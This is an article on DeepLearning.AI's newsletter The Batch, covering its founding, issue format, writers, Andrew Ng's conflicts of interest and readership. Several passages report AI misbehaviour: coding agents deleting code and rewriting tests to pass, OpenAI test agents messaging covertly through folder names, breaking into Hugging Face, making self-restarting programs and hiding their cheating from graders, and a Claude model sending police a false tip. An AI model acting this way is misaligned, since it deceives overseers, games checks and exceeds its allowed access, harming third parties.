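# The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's weekly newsletter: its founding, format and readership

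## What is The Batch, and how did it begin?

The Batch is a free weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence. DeepLearning.AI, a Californian company that makes online courses, has published it since April 2019. Each issue starts with a letter from the company's founder, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, followed by news stories and summaries of research papers. DeepLearning.AI recommends the newsletter in a post on its student forum, titled *Stay Ahead in AI*, as a "hype-free" analysis of how AI is shaping technology, business and society. The newsletter grew out of Ng's teaching business and, more directly, a book he had not finished.

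### Andrew Ng and DeepLearning.AI

Ng was born in London in 1976, grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore, and earned his degrees in the United States. He joined the Stanford University faculty in 2002, later directed its AI laboratory, and remains an adjunct professor there. In 2011 he started Google Brain, which used Google's computers to train very large neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. One of these networks ran on 16,000 processor cores and learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos without being told which images contained cats. Ng became chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014 and resigned in March 2017.

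In October 2011 Stanford put a version of Andrew Ng's machine learning course online, and over 100,000 people registered. The next year he and his Stanford colleague Daphne Koller founded Coursera, an online course website that now has millions of users. He founded DeepLearning.AI in 2017, soon after leaving Baidu.

The company's main product is courses, many of which it sells through Coursera in sets called specializations. In 2019 it was promoting a Deep Learning Specialization, on how neural networks work and how to train them, and a newer series on TensorFlow, Google's software library for building them. Ng taught the two most popular courses on Coursera that year. In September 2024 the company said on its web page *Become a DeepLearning.AI Member* that over 7 million people had taken its courses. In January 2026 Ng used his letter in The Batch to announce a course in which people who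 have never coded build an app with AI in under half an hour.

Ng, who signs the newsletter's opening letter, also has business interests beyond teaching in the industry it covers. He founded Landing AI, which sells AI software to companies, and in January 2018 he launched AI Fund, which began with $175 million to invest in AI start-ups. In April 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, one of the industry's largest companies.

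### The first issue and the unfinished book

The oldest issue in The Batch's web archive is dated 17 April 2019. Its title is a string of headlines, beginning *Initializing Neural Networks Tutorial, Automatic Annotation, The Robots are Winning*. Ng's letter was two short paragraphs. He wrote that his team was "busily wrapping up" a book called *Machine Learning Yearning* and would meanwhile like to send regular updates on AI, with an emphasis on helping readers build a career or business in it. He asked how to make the updates more useful. He also wrote about climate change and a symposium he had recently hosted at Stanford, where researchers presented work on predicting wildfires and running electricity grids more efficiently. The web archive shows the name "The Batch" above the issue, but Ng referred only to "regular updates" in the letter.

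After the letter, the issue carried an interactive tutorial on choosing a neural network's starting values, five news items (on automation and jobs, a tool for labelling images, drone deliveries in Canberra, investment in two language-processing start-ups, and the European Commission's ethics guidelines), and an advertisement for DeepLearning.AI's TensorFlow courses. The writers emphasized careers from the beginning, noting in the item on drones that there were openings for specialists in computer vision and navigation.

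The book Ng mentioned was a practical guide for people who run machine learning projects. When a system performs badly, its developers can gather more data, train it for longer, enlarge the network or try many other changes, and it is rarely obvious which will help. Ng warned in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) that a team can waste months if it chooses poorly. He argued that most such problems leave clues that a developer can learn to read.

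Ng had been working on the book for nearly three years, and perhaps longer, when the first newsletter came out. The data science website KDnuggets described the plan in June 2016, in *New Andrew Ng Machine Learning Book Under Construction, Free Draft Chapters*. Readers would learn how to set aside data for tuning a system and for testing it, how to sort its mistakes into types, and how to tell bias from variance. A system with high bias does badly even on its training examples, while one with high variance does well on those but badly on new ones, so the two problems need different fixes. Ng also planned to cover comparisons with human performance, and when to use one network for a whole job, from raw input to final answer, instead of splitting the work into stages.

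KDnuggets gave the planned length as about 100 pages, in chapters of one or two pages each. Ng kept the chapters short so that a project leader who was convinced of some advice could print the relevant pages for teammates who were not. His example was the advice to settle on a single-number evaluation metric, one score by which a team ranks every version of its system. DeepLearning.AI was teaching the same idea in its paid courses and advertised the lesson in the newsletter in July 2019.

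*Machine Learning Yearning* may not have been as close to finished as "wrapping up" suggested. The copy on DeepLearning.AI's website is a 2022 file with a 2018 copyright date, and its pages still have the word "Draft" at the foot. The company gives the book away and describes it as an introduction to developing machine learning algorithms.

The book may also have supplied the newsletter's first readers. In 2016 its website offered free draft chapters, as Ng finished them, to people who joined an email list by 24 June. They had asked to hear from Ng about machine learning, so they would have been the obvious people to send a newsletter on the subject. His first letter also mentioned the book without explaining what it was, which would suit readers who already knew about it. But this is a guess, since Ng did not write where the addresses came from, and DeepLearning.AI could also have invited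 the many students it had enrolled by then.

### April or August 2019?

Some accounts date the launch of The Batch to August 2019, four months after the oldest issue in the archive. The discrepancy probably arose because the issue numbering seems to have started twice.

The web address of the 17 April issue ends in the Roman numeral "issue-i". The archive lists a second batch of stories for 24 April, including one on attempts to fill in the redacted passages of the Mueller Report with language models. It dates the stories from issue XVI, *AI for Artists, Relief for Programmers, Diagnosing Heart Disease, Emotional Un-Intelligence*, to 31 July 2019, fifteen weeks after the first issue, so the newsletter came out every week during that period.

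Three weeks later, The Batch published *Clothes That Thwart Surveillance, DeepMind in the Hot Seat, BERT's Revenge*, an issue whose web address ends in "issue-1", with an ordinary numeral. Ng's letter in it announced a new office in Medellín, Colombia, as the Latin American headquarters of DeepLearning.AI, Landing AI and AI Fund. DeepLearning.AI also published the letter on a separate page, *DeepLearning.AI Opens Medellin Office* (2019), dated 21 August 2019.

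The Batch already had its name, weekly routine and readers before "issue-1" went out. In an email on 14 August, a week before that issue, Ng described how his team, which included the former *Wall Street Journal* editor Ted Greenwald, chose the stories each week. He also said he hoped that The Batch was "becoming a useful part of your week". In "issue-1", he did not welcome readers to a new publication or explain what the newsletter was for.

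The numbering of later issues closely matches a weekly count from 21 August 2019. The review of 2019's biggest stories is issue 19, which falls on Christmas Day by that count. The review of 2025 is issue 333, one more than the count gives for Christmas week, so at some point the company either sent an extra issue or skipped a number.

The size of the archive is another check on the start date. In spring 2026 the archive of whole issues held 361 posts. The newest was the thirteenth after number 333, which would make it number 346. If the newsletter had begun in August 2019, the archive would have about fifteen more posts than expected. Adding eighteen weekly issues from 17 April to 14 August would bring the expected total to 364, three more than the archive held.

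The first issue therefore dates from 17 April 2019, and the present numbering began in August. The addresses and dates make it fairly safe to infer that the company restarted the count, but its reason is less clear. Ng mentioned no change in his letters of 14 and 21 August, and a new system for publishing the issues on the web could explain the new numbers as well as an editorial decision could.

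### From 2019 to 2026

The Batch is primarily an email newsletter, but DeepLearning.AI also keeps the issues on its website, where people can read them without subscribing. The archive has six posts for 31 July 2019, one for the complete issue and one for each of its five stories. Ng's letters also have their own pages, and by September 2024 the site's menu had separate sections for letters and research stories. The archive is a useful record of what the newsletter's writers thought important in a given week, and readers can find a story from 2019 without knowing which issue it was in.

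The company later added a second newsletter, Data Points, which was free like The Batch. In an undated announcement, *Sign up for Data Points*, the company said readers of The Batch had "always asked" for something quicker to read, accessible to everyone and more frequent. Data Points would have six new stories twice a week, chosen by the company's editors, with the main details of each and a note on why it mattered. Every edition would also quote Ng's latest letter, which would direct readers back to The Batch.

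The announcement gives no launch date, but Data Points was running by September 2024, when the website's menu listed it next to The Batch. It was still running at the start of 2026. In a New Year edition, *Readers' highest hopes for AI in 2026, Part One*, the editors collected readers' hopes and pointed them to that week's issue of The Batch, which had hopes from well-known people in the field. DeepLearning.AI had promised that Data Points would contain "no ads, no come-ons", but it was no longer fully keeping that promise by the New Year edition, which ended with "a special offer for our community" concerning something the company had recently launched.

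The Batch changed its publication day at about the same time. In 2019 it came out on Wednesdays, and the last Wednesday issue before the change was that of 17 December 2025. The banner on the original email of the next issue is dated Friday 26 December (The Batch, 2025), and the New Year issue followed on Friday 2 January 2026. Ng did not mention the new day in his December letter. Both Friday issues fell in a holiday fortnight, but the newsletter had kept to Wednesdays over the previous year's holidays, with issues on 25 December and 1 January in the archive. This suggests that the change was more than a holiday delay.

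## What does an issue contain?

A typical issue of The Batch opens with Ng's letter, followed by an advertisement for something DeepLearning.AI offers and a handful of news items. The writers divide each news item into short passages under bold labels such as "What's new" and "Why it matters", in much the same order every week, so regular readers know where to find the facts and the newsletter's opinion.

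### One issue from top to bottom

A typical example is The Batch's *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, from November 2026. Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, and Ng devoted his whole letter of about 340 words to him. (Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, after the issue went out.) Ng wrote that Huang had made "serious mistakes" but was a hero of the AI world. He recalled that Huang had supported his teams at Stanford and Google when Ng first pushed to train neural networks on graphics chips. He ended by advising everyone else that a team should be able to survive the loss of any member, but that each member should still try to do indispensable work, and signed off with "Keep building!"

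Below his name is a box headed "A message from DeepLearning.AI", which in this issue offered readers 20 percent off tickets to the company's conference in New York. The news follows, starting with a story about Huang's resignation. The next story reports that the AI company Anthropic had cut the price of its Claude Fable model by 20 percent and begun selling shares to the public. The title also lists a story about the company World Labs releasing Atlas to developers.

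The lower part of an issue is mostly notices and links. The email of 17 September included a notice for The Batch's sister newsletter, Data Points, between two news items. It had a link to job openings at Ng's companies and an address for feedback after the last item (The Batch, 2025).

### The Nvidia story, label by label

Each news item has a headline and a summary of a sentence or two, followed by labels. One story, about Nvidia, has five labels.

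Under "What's new", the writers give the event, so a reader in a hurry can stop there. Here they reported that Huang had had a relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that supplies computing power to Chinese AI companies. According to the story, US intelligence personnel had concluded in 2025 that the executive was passing information to China, and Huang resigned after *The New York Times* published the allegations and a relationship with an employee also came to light. The writers were not quite consistent about whether the spying was established. In the summary they called the executive a "possible asset" of Chinese intelligence, but a few lines later they wrote that nothing indicated Huang knew the executive "was a spy".

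The writers used the "How it works" section for background, though the label suits a story about a new product better than one about a scandal. They explained that the US government restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but that the chips can legally go to data centres in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese customers. They then gave a chronology. A Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed spent $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips and other equipment between June 2024 and February 2026. In late 2024 US officials visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia and found Nvidia chips still in their boxes, as though someone meant to ship them elsewhere. Nvidia later said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed was evading the restrictions. The chronology continues to the board's emergency meeting on 11 November and its aftermath. The section is about 450 words long, nearly half of the story.

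"Yes, but" presents a fact or argument that complicates the story. The Batch pointed out that Huang had held his views on selling chips to China long before the relationship began, since readers might suspect that it had shaped them. "Why it matters" covered the consequences for people who work in AI. Nvidia invests in many AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and its interim chief executive had promised to be more "disciplined" with its money, so The Batch suggested that Nvidia's role as a "lender of last resort" might shrink.

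The story closes with "We're thinking", three sentences of the newsletter's own opinion, in this case that American export controls on chips are ineffective and counterproductive. The label marks the end of the reporting, but opinion also appears earlier in the story, where "Why it matters" opens with the judgement that Huang's tenure "tremendously benefitted" AI.

### How the labels settled

The first issue of The Batch, in April 2019, already had "What's new", "How it works", "Why it matters" and "Yes, but". It had no "We're thinking", and the writers ended each item in whatever way suited the story. The item on drone deliveries ended with a "Smart take" that the business was unproven but large companies were betting on it. Two others ended with a "Bottom line". The story about automation and jobs had a "Silver lining", that engineers could design AI to create work for people, and the one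 about European ethics guidelines had "The hitch", that nobody could enforce them.

By the summer "We're thinking" had become the usual ending. It closed four of the five items in The Batch of 31 July 2019 and four of the five in The Batch of 14 August, with one research story in each issue ending with "Takeaway" instead. In an undated issue from the same year, however, The Batch (2019) used "Our take", "Takeaway" and "We're thinking" for different stories, and ended one about a start-up with "The Tallinn Effect", after its investor Jaan Tallinn. All four items in the issue of 17 September 2025 ended with "We're thinking".

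The new label, "We're thinking," made it clearer that the opinion was that of the people who wrote the story. A phrase like "Bottom line" presents an opinion as the conclusion that the facts lead to. The writers have also used the space for jokes. In August 2019, the newsletter's entire opinion on a story about whether an AI system could be named as an inventor was "Don't tell patent trolls about this."

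### Extra labels for research papers

Research stories need more explanation than business news, so the writers add two labels for them. "Key insight" comes before the technical details and gives the idea the paper depends on. "Results" comes after them and gives the measurements.

For example, a story in The Batch of 14 August 2019 described a weakness of convolutional networks, a type of neural network for recognising images. If a picture moves sideways by a single pixel, the network may classify it as something different. The problem comes from the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network. In max pooling, for example, the network divides the image into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each. Take a row of eight pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. In windows of two, the largest values are 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one pixel to become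 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the stripes are lost.

Under "Key insight", the writers explained that Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, had broken this shrinking operation and two similar ones into steps and designed a more stable version of each. He drew on a theorem from signal processing about how often one must sample a signal to preserve it. Under "How it works", they described his version of max pooling, in which the windows overlap and the network blurs the values before discarding any, so a small shift produces only a small change. Under "Results", they reported that the new layers raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by up to 2 percent. A reader who skipped "How it works" would still have learned what the idea was and how much it helped.

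The writers also use "Results" for bad news. In the issue of 17 September 2025, The Batch covered the Energy-Based Transformer, a language model that starts with a rough guess at the next word and improves it in steps. The researchers' models needed about ten times as much computation as ordinary ones to reach the same performance, although they improved slightly faster as the computation increased. The writers made up the label "Energy-based model basics" for that story because few readers would have known what such a model was.

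The newsletter now presents new AI models in something close to a data sheet. In spring 2026, The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* listed the essentials of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in seven bullet points, including its training data, performance and price. The list for a video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI has an "Undisclosed" entry, where the writers noted that xAI had revealed nothing about how it built the system. This helps readers compare products, because companies seldom advertise what they have not disclosed.

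### How long are the items?

In his letter of 14 August 2019, Ng told readers of The Batch that its average article was about 300 words, while a typical newspaper article had more than 1,000. He wrote that his team summarised the news as concisely as possible so that people could read it quickly. The five items in that issue average roughly 300 words, matching his figure.

The items have since become much longer. These are approximate word counts for two stories from 2019 and six from 2026:

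| Date | Subject of the item | Words |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | A tool for labelling images | 185 |
| August 2019 | Shift-invariant networks | 345 |
| Spring 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super | 965 |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI's deal with Amazon | 945 |
| Spring 2026 | xAI's video generator | 585 |
| Spring 2026 | Recursive language models | 695 |
| October 2026 | Runaway AI agents | 815 |
| November 2026 | Huang's resignation | 975 |

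The six stories from 2026 average about 830 words, and the longest is close to the newspaper length that Ng used as a contrast. Six stories are a small sample, but the four from spring 2026 make up the complete news section of one issue and average about 800 words. That issue had one fewer item than the issue of 14 August 2019 but about twice as much news text.

Much of the growth is in technical detail. The "Results" passage in the 2019 story on shift-invariant networks has 27 words. The one in the 2026 story on recursive language models, which use code to search a long document instead of reading it all at once, has about 240 words and includes scores for several models on two tests. An engineer choosing between models may want those numbers, but the newsletter is no longer the quick read Ng described.

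### The opening letter

Ng's letters have grown longer too. His letter of 14 August 2019 has about 100 words, while the one in *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (September 2026) has about 850 and a cartoon. In the later letter, Ng makes an argument about the dangers of AI and compares an AI agent to a hammer. If he dents a wall with a hammer, the fault is his. In 2019 he generally wrote a greeting and some news, such as a report on the company's "Pie & AI" meetups.

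The letter has no fixed subject, but many letters give advice on finding a job or doing it well. On 17 September 2025, Ng described what his teams had learned from coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. One agent had deleted all of a project's code, which the team had backed up. Another had changed the tests so that its program would pass them. Ng recommended focusing tests on the deeper parts of a system, because a mistake there can take weeks to surface, while a fault on a web page is usually easy to see.

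Other letters are more personal. In the summer of 2020, Ng wrote about celebrating his grandfather's 102nd birthday on Zoom with relatives in five places, and about trying to teach his toddler the alphabet. He also wrote about the murder of George Floyd and about US visa rules for foreign students. Politics and public policy have remained regular subjects. In October 2024, he wrote about the veto of a California AI safety bill he had opposed, and about geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. He also uses the letter to announce DeepLearning.AI's courses and tools.

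Readers sometimes reply in large numbers. In August 2020, Ng asked what values the AI community stood for and received 55 pages of emailed replies. He wrote the following week that he had enjoyed reading all of them.

In 2019 Ng ended his letters with "Keep learning". By early 2026 his usual phrase was "Keep building!", which closes his letters on Hollywood and on job insecurity. He varies it to suit the subject, ending a letter about coding agents with "Keep testing!" Sometimes he works the phrase into his last sentence, as when he told readers in a letter on the job market to "keep learning and keep building". He has not explained the change in any of these letters, but it fits a theme of his recent ones, that AI now lets almost anyone make software, so a reader need not finish learning before starting to build.

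### Special issues

Several times a year, the newsletter devotes an issue to a single theme. Two of these issues appear at the end of December and the beginning of January. The Batch reviewed the year's top stories in 2019 and still does. Its review of 2025 covered five developments: AI companies poaching one another's staff, better reasoning models, agents that write code, the effect of data centres on economic growth, and China's response to American technology policy.

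Outsiders write most of the New Year issue, which looks ahead. In January 2026, six guests, including the researchers Adji Bousso Dieng and Sharon Zhou, gave their hopes for the year. The previous year's six included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister. Ng still wrote the opening letter, and in 2026 he proposed in it a new test of whether a machine has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly the ability to do the intellectual work that people can.

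Other themes have followed current events. In 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, The Batch published an issue on medicine. Ng opened it by writing about his father, a practising doctor, and the issue included an interview with Eric Topol, a prominent advocate of medical AI. Several of its stories start with the label "The problem". In one, the problem is that an infection can become fatal before doctors notice the signs, and the story describes an alarm system that looks for those signs in patients' records.

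On 17 June 2020, The Batch published a special issue on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. It covered techniques from six large companies, including Google and Facebook. The theme suited DeepLearning.AI, because Ng opened the issue by announcing its new courses on the same subject. Another issue, on careers, replaced the week's news with five guides to learning machine learning, gaining practical experience, overcoming social obstacles, getting a job and keeping up with the field.

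### Halloween

The Halloween issue is the most elaborate of the regular specials. The first, *Daemon Spawn, AGI Takeover, Deepfake Deluge, Bias Crisis* (30 October 2019), examined six fears about AI, including mass unemployment and a collapse in research funding. It replaced the usual labels with "The fear" for the worst case, "What could go wrong" and "Behind the worries" for the reasons behind it, and "How scared should you be" for the newsletter's assessment. Each item ended with "What to do".

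Ng's Halloween letters were jokes at first. In 2019 he listed unlikely reasons for the failure of an AI project, such as a poltergeist in the hardware. The 2021 issue, *Halloween Special! Monsters of AI Including Tech Giants, Explosive Drones, Surveillance Democracies*, opened with riddles and a drawing of him in a panda costume. His 2023 and 2024 letters argued seriously against claims that AI could wipe out humanity. In 2026 he wrote only a short introduction.

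By 2021 the writers had also changed two of the labels, to "Horror stories" and "Facing the fear". Both labels appear in The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), whose first item, "Dawn of the Agents", is about AI agents escaping human control. Under "The fear", the writers imagined agents that organise themselves into societies, break into computers and copy themselves faster than anyone can delete them, like zombies.

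The "Horror stories" are real incidents. The longest is about a test OpenAI ran in July 2026, in which agents had to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found that they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of an internal system. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned one another work. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and built programs that restarted themselves after deletion. Other stories involve Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

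Under "How scared should you be", the writers argued that these agents were trying to pass a test, not plotting against humanity. Most had already obtained the answer by cheating. They stayed in Hugging Face's systems to learn how OpenAI would grade the test, so that they could hide the cheating from a check that the grader did not make. The writers still took the danger seriously, noting that the agents had recognised the break-in as unethical and carried on, and that they had made up for a lack of unusual skill by making many attempts.

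"Facing the fear" recommends isolated test environments and passwords that soon expire. It also reports OpenAI's statement that its monitoring tools would have caught the breach more than a day in advance if the company had been using them on that test. It concludes that developers need better engineering and safety practices rather than a pause in AI development.

"AI Goes Rogue", the 2019 item on the same fear, had no such incidents to describe. It described a hypothetical superintelligent machine crashing markets or launching missiles, called the idea that general intelligence would emerge from the AI of the day "pure speculation", and told readers they had plenty of time to work on safeguards. The item seven years later still told readers not to panic, but it did so after a long list of things that had already gone wrong.

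## Who writes The Batch, and whose views does it carry?

Ng signs the letter at the top of each issue. The news stories below it are unsigned, and DeepLearning.AI does not name the editors and freelance writers who help produce them.

### The editors and freelancers

Ng gave his clearest account of the staff on 14 August 2019, when he told readers of The Batch that the team met every week to discuss the most important news, papers and breakthroughs. He named one colleague, the former *Wall Street Journal* editor Ted Greenwald, but did not give his title, and it is unclear whether Greenwald still works on the newsletter. Ng wrote "we" and "our" throughout, so he probably had a say in choosing the stories, at least in the first year.

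In April 2026 the newsletter advertised on the job website Built In for freelancers to summarise recent papers for its research stories. The notice, titled *The Batch Research Writer*, sought graduate students and postdocs in machine learning who could write clearly for readers new to the field. The work was remote, with a negotiable fee, and the website classed it as entry level. Writers would follow the newsletter's "established format", which helps to explain why stories by different people read so much alike. It is unclear from the notice how many stories freelancers write or how heavily the editors revise them.

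The employer profile beneath the notice belonged to AI Fund, Ng's investment company, not DeepLearning.AI. The two companies may share a recruiting account, but the profile suggests that Ng does not keep the newsletter entirely separate from his other businesses.

Readers cannot tell which stories the freelancers wrote. A long news story from summer 2026, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, has no byline. The publishing-software company Ghost has a directory page for *The Batch* that credits a March 2025 post to "Analytics DeepLearning.AI", which looks like the name of an office account. The missing names matter most for research stories. A graduate student who summarises a paper may know its authors or be competing with them, and readers cannot check. It is also hard to know whose opinion "We're thinking" gives, since "we" could mean the writer, the editors or the whole company.

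### A free newsletter with something to sell

The Batch is free, but DeepLearning.AI uses it to advertise its own products. The issue of 14 August 2019 had an interactive tutorial above the news and an advertisement for the Deep Learning Specialization between the third and fourth stories. In the autumn of 2026, the advertisement came before the news. On 18 September, DeepLearning.AI used that space to promote a phone app for following courses and AI news, and by 31 October it was advertising tickets to AI Dev, its conference in New York.

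DeepLearning.AI does not appear to sell space to outside advertisers. The advertisements in these issues promote its own offerings, though they also give other businesses publicity. In November 2026, The Batch advertised conference tickets that each came with more than $850 in free credits, plans and trials from 13 software tools, naming Oracle, Neo4j and two others. Other issues have advertised courses made with Google and with CrewAI, which makes software for building teams of AI agents. It is unclear from the advertisements whether any of these companies paid DeepLearning.AI, which would make the arrangement closer to ordinary sponsorship.

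Ng sometimes promotes The Batch himself. In June 2025 he wrote in the newsletter that he likes to ask job applicants how they keep up with AI, because he finds the answer a good guide to their skill. His examples of good strategies began with reading The Batch and taking short courses, and he added a smiling emoji to acknowledge the plug.

### The letter of September 2026

Ng has argued in his letters for years that people exaggerate the dangers of AI. In his letter of 18 September 2026, he responded to two weeks of unusually loud warnings. According to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026), they began when an Anthropic researcher resigned on 8 September and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives.

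Ng told readers of The Batch that he saw no increase in the risk of human extinction over the previous few months, because the theories about it were the same "science fiction scenarios" as before. He thought the biggest change was in AI's ability to attack computer systems, which he took seriously because agents will tirelessly try one tactic after another and combine several small flaws into one attack. But he believed defenders would have the advantage in the long run, because they know more about their own systems and each attempted attack takes time and may alert them. He added that the world had not ended even though anyone could already get powerful models with the safeguards removed, using open-weight models that their makers publish for others to download and run. On biological weapons, he cited David Bellamy's argument that the hard part is laboratory work and manufacturing, not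 intelligence.

Ng also discussed the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. He blamed faults in how OpenAI had isolated and monitored the agents, and he wanted the company to fix those faults. He thought the press had made too much of the number of agents. Some publications had reported a swarm of 1,200, and he noted that his laptop was running about 1,300 processes as he wrote. The numbers are comparable, but most processes on a laptop do fixed, routine jobs, while the agents were assigning one another work. Ng acknowledged that getting so many agents to work in parallel was a significant advance, but he did not discuss how they had organised themselves.

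He argued against pausing AI development because America's adversaries would not stop and because engineers have to discover problems in practice before they can fix them. A ten-year pause, he argued, would therefore delay the fixes by about ten years. The second reason is weaker if a pause applies only to building more powerful models, because researchers could keep studying the existing ones.

In the most contentious part of the letter, Ng attributed the spread of fear to "what appears to be a well orchestrated PR campaign". He suggested that companies might want to attract attention, make their technology seem more powerful or obtain regulations that hurt their competitors. A newer motive, he added, is that a company can blame an "out-of-control agent" for damage it caused itself. He did not name anyone who had organised a campaign or give evidence of coordination. Constantin instead found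 that people were imitating the researcher's resignation post. It reached 150 million views, and within days other technology workers were copying its format as a joke.

Three days after Ng's letter, the Indian news site Newslaundry published *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026). Samrat X and Sharma accepted that the heads of AI companies might have selfish reasons for calling for a slowdown, but argued that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

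The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew nearly the opposite lesson in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, though he was not answering Ng. He called the break-in a wake-up call and expected more such attacks, since nobody can guarantee to prevent them. He wanted the industry to slow down, or to pause until it had improved its security, but thought companies would do so only if the law made them liable for the harm they cause.

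Ng and Marcus agree that people, not agents, are responsible for what agents do. But Ng saw no reason why sound engineering could not make agents "extremely safe", while Marcus saw no assurance that it would. The break-in partly supports both views, because OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have caught it but was not using them.

### Do the letters and the news stories disagree?

Ng and the newsletter's writers have both covered the Hugging Face break-in several times, so their opinions can be compared. Ng first responded in July 2026, in a letter titled *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. When Hugging Face tried to analyse records of the attack with a commercial AI model, the model refused on safety grounds. The company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, which it could run on its own computers without sending stolen passwords to anyone else. Ng concluded that open models make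 everyone safer, and he accused their proprietary competitors of lobbying to restrict them. He returned to the subject in another letter, which he began by reporting that his own team had had a similar experience (The Batch).

The issue that carried that second letter also ran a news story about the attack, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The story reported the same refusals and called the problem "frustrating". Its "We're thinking" section, however, focused on OpenAI, which had trained its models to find security weaknesses, given them a hacking test and removed some of their safeguards. It concluded that whoever removes known safety measures "owns what happens next". Ng complained that safeguards were too strict, while the story criticized OpenAI for removing some. Both can be right, because the defenders and the attackers were using different models.

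The writers also included evidence that makes the break-in look less like a simple accident. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had found that all five leading models it examined tried to cheat on its hacking tests. They did so in at least 8 to 14 percent of cases, by the institute's estimate. In September Ng treated the break-in mainly as a failure of OpenAI's test environment. If several companies' models tend to cheat, a better test environment would contain the problem without removing its cause.

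In the Halloween story, the writers rejected a pause, as Ng had. But they also reported OpenAI's explanation that its training had reinforced cheating, and they argued that developers must train agents to stop when they cannot finish a task within the rules, whereas Ng had mentioned only isolation and monitoring as things to fix. By their count, only some of the 1,200 agents broke into Hugging Face, so the press reports that Ng had called "technically accurate" were wrong.

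The language also differs. In September, Ng objected to journalists who write about agents as though they were people. Fortune's headline *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) fits his complaint, and some of his own newsletter's prose does too. Six weeks after his objection, the writers said in The Batch that agents had "conspired with each other online". They were exaggerating for Halloween and corrected the impression further down.

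In the November issue on Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, Ng wrote the tribute and left the scandal to the writers. Under "We're thinking", the writers opposed export controls on chips, which Ng did not mention. They recommended "openness" instead, a cause he often supports.

In all these examples the writers add facts that complicate Ng's account, but they never oppose him on policy. He may approve the opinions before publication, or he may have hired people who already agreed with him. The examples cover only two subjects, both from 2026, so the writers may have been more independent on others.

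### Disclosing Ng's interests

Ng has often disclosed his connections when writing about his own companies. In issue 62 of The Batch, from October 2020, he announced a Landing AI product for detecting faulty goods in factories and noted that he was the company's chief executive. When AI Fund raised $190 million in 2025, he called it "our new fund". In the letter about Huang, he mentioned that he had also written a tribute to Huang for *Time* magazine.

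The web archive is less informative. It summarises an autumn 2025 issue with one sentence from The Batch, about a LandingAI product that converts PDF files into text an AI model can read. Readers who see only that sentence won't learn that Ng founded LandingAI.

The news stories disclose such connections less consistently. The November story on Nvidia did not mention Ng's history with Huang. Subscribers could read about it in the letter above, but a visitor who opened the story on its own web page might not see it. The July story on the Hugging Face break-in did not mention DeepLearning.AI's dealings with OpenAI or Hugging Face. By October, DeepLearning.AI was advertising speakers from both companies at its conference, in a box just above the story about OpenAI's agents. This does not seem to have softened the coverage, which listed several other incidents involving the agents and described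 OpenAI's tests as "deliberately lax".

Ng's seat on Amazon's board creates a more serious conflict of interest. Amazon announced his appointment on 11 April 2024 (Associated Press, *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors*, 2024). The appointment had taken effect two days earlier, and Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic (AWSInsider, *Amazon Recruits AI Luminary Andrew Ng to Its Board*, 2024). A director has a duty to act in the company's interests, and The Batch regularly covers Amazon, Anthropic and their competitors.

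The conflict also affects how readers might judge the September letter. Ng gave several reasons AI companies might profit from spreading fear. He did not mention that Amazon, AI Fund and DeepLearning.AI have a financial interest in AI development continuing without a pause.

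## How many people read it, and how does it compare with other AI newsletters?

DeepLearning.AI has advertised that The Batch reaches more than 2 million people, which would put it level with the largest AI email newsletters. But the company does not seem to have published a subscriber count, and no independent count appears to exist.

### What the company claims

The figure of 2 million comes from job advertisements. According to the notice for freelance writers that appeared on Built In in April 2026, The Batch "reaches over 2 million machine learning professionals and students worldwide". An undated notice on Handshake, a job website for students, has identical text (The Batch's *Freelance Writer*), so the two are really one claim. The company may have reused the sentence without checking whether the number had changed. Neither notice explains who is included in the figure.

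The company's other claims are vaguer. *Stay Ahead in AI*, an undated forum post, invited students to join "millions of deep learners who rely on The Batch every week". This is a stronger claim than the one in the job notices, because people can receive a newsletter without relying on it or even opening it. *Sign up for Data Points* called The Batch "the AI newsletter with the most subscribers in the world", but gave no number. That announcement is also undated, but is probably from 2024 or earlier, since Data Points was running by September 2024. In July 2026 DeepLearning.AI was making a narrower claim, that The Batch was "the largest weekly AI newsletter".

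*Best AI Newsletters*, by the marketing writer Will Francis, gives a much lower figure of "hundreds of thousands" of subscribers. Francis was probably guessing, since he gave a specific number for almost every other newsletter on his list, often to the nearest thousand. Both figures could be right if the company's 2 million includes people who don't subscribe.

### Reach, subscribers and opens

A newsletter's subscriber count is the number of addresses on its email list. Some belong to people who have stopped reading, so careful publishers regularly delete inactive addresses. Reach has no fixed definition and can include website visitors, social media followers and readers of the publisher's other newsletters. Anyone can read The Batch on the web without giving an address, so it could reach 2 million people with a much shorter email list.

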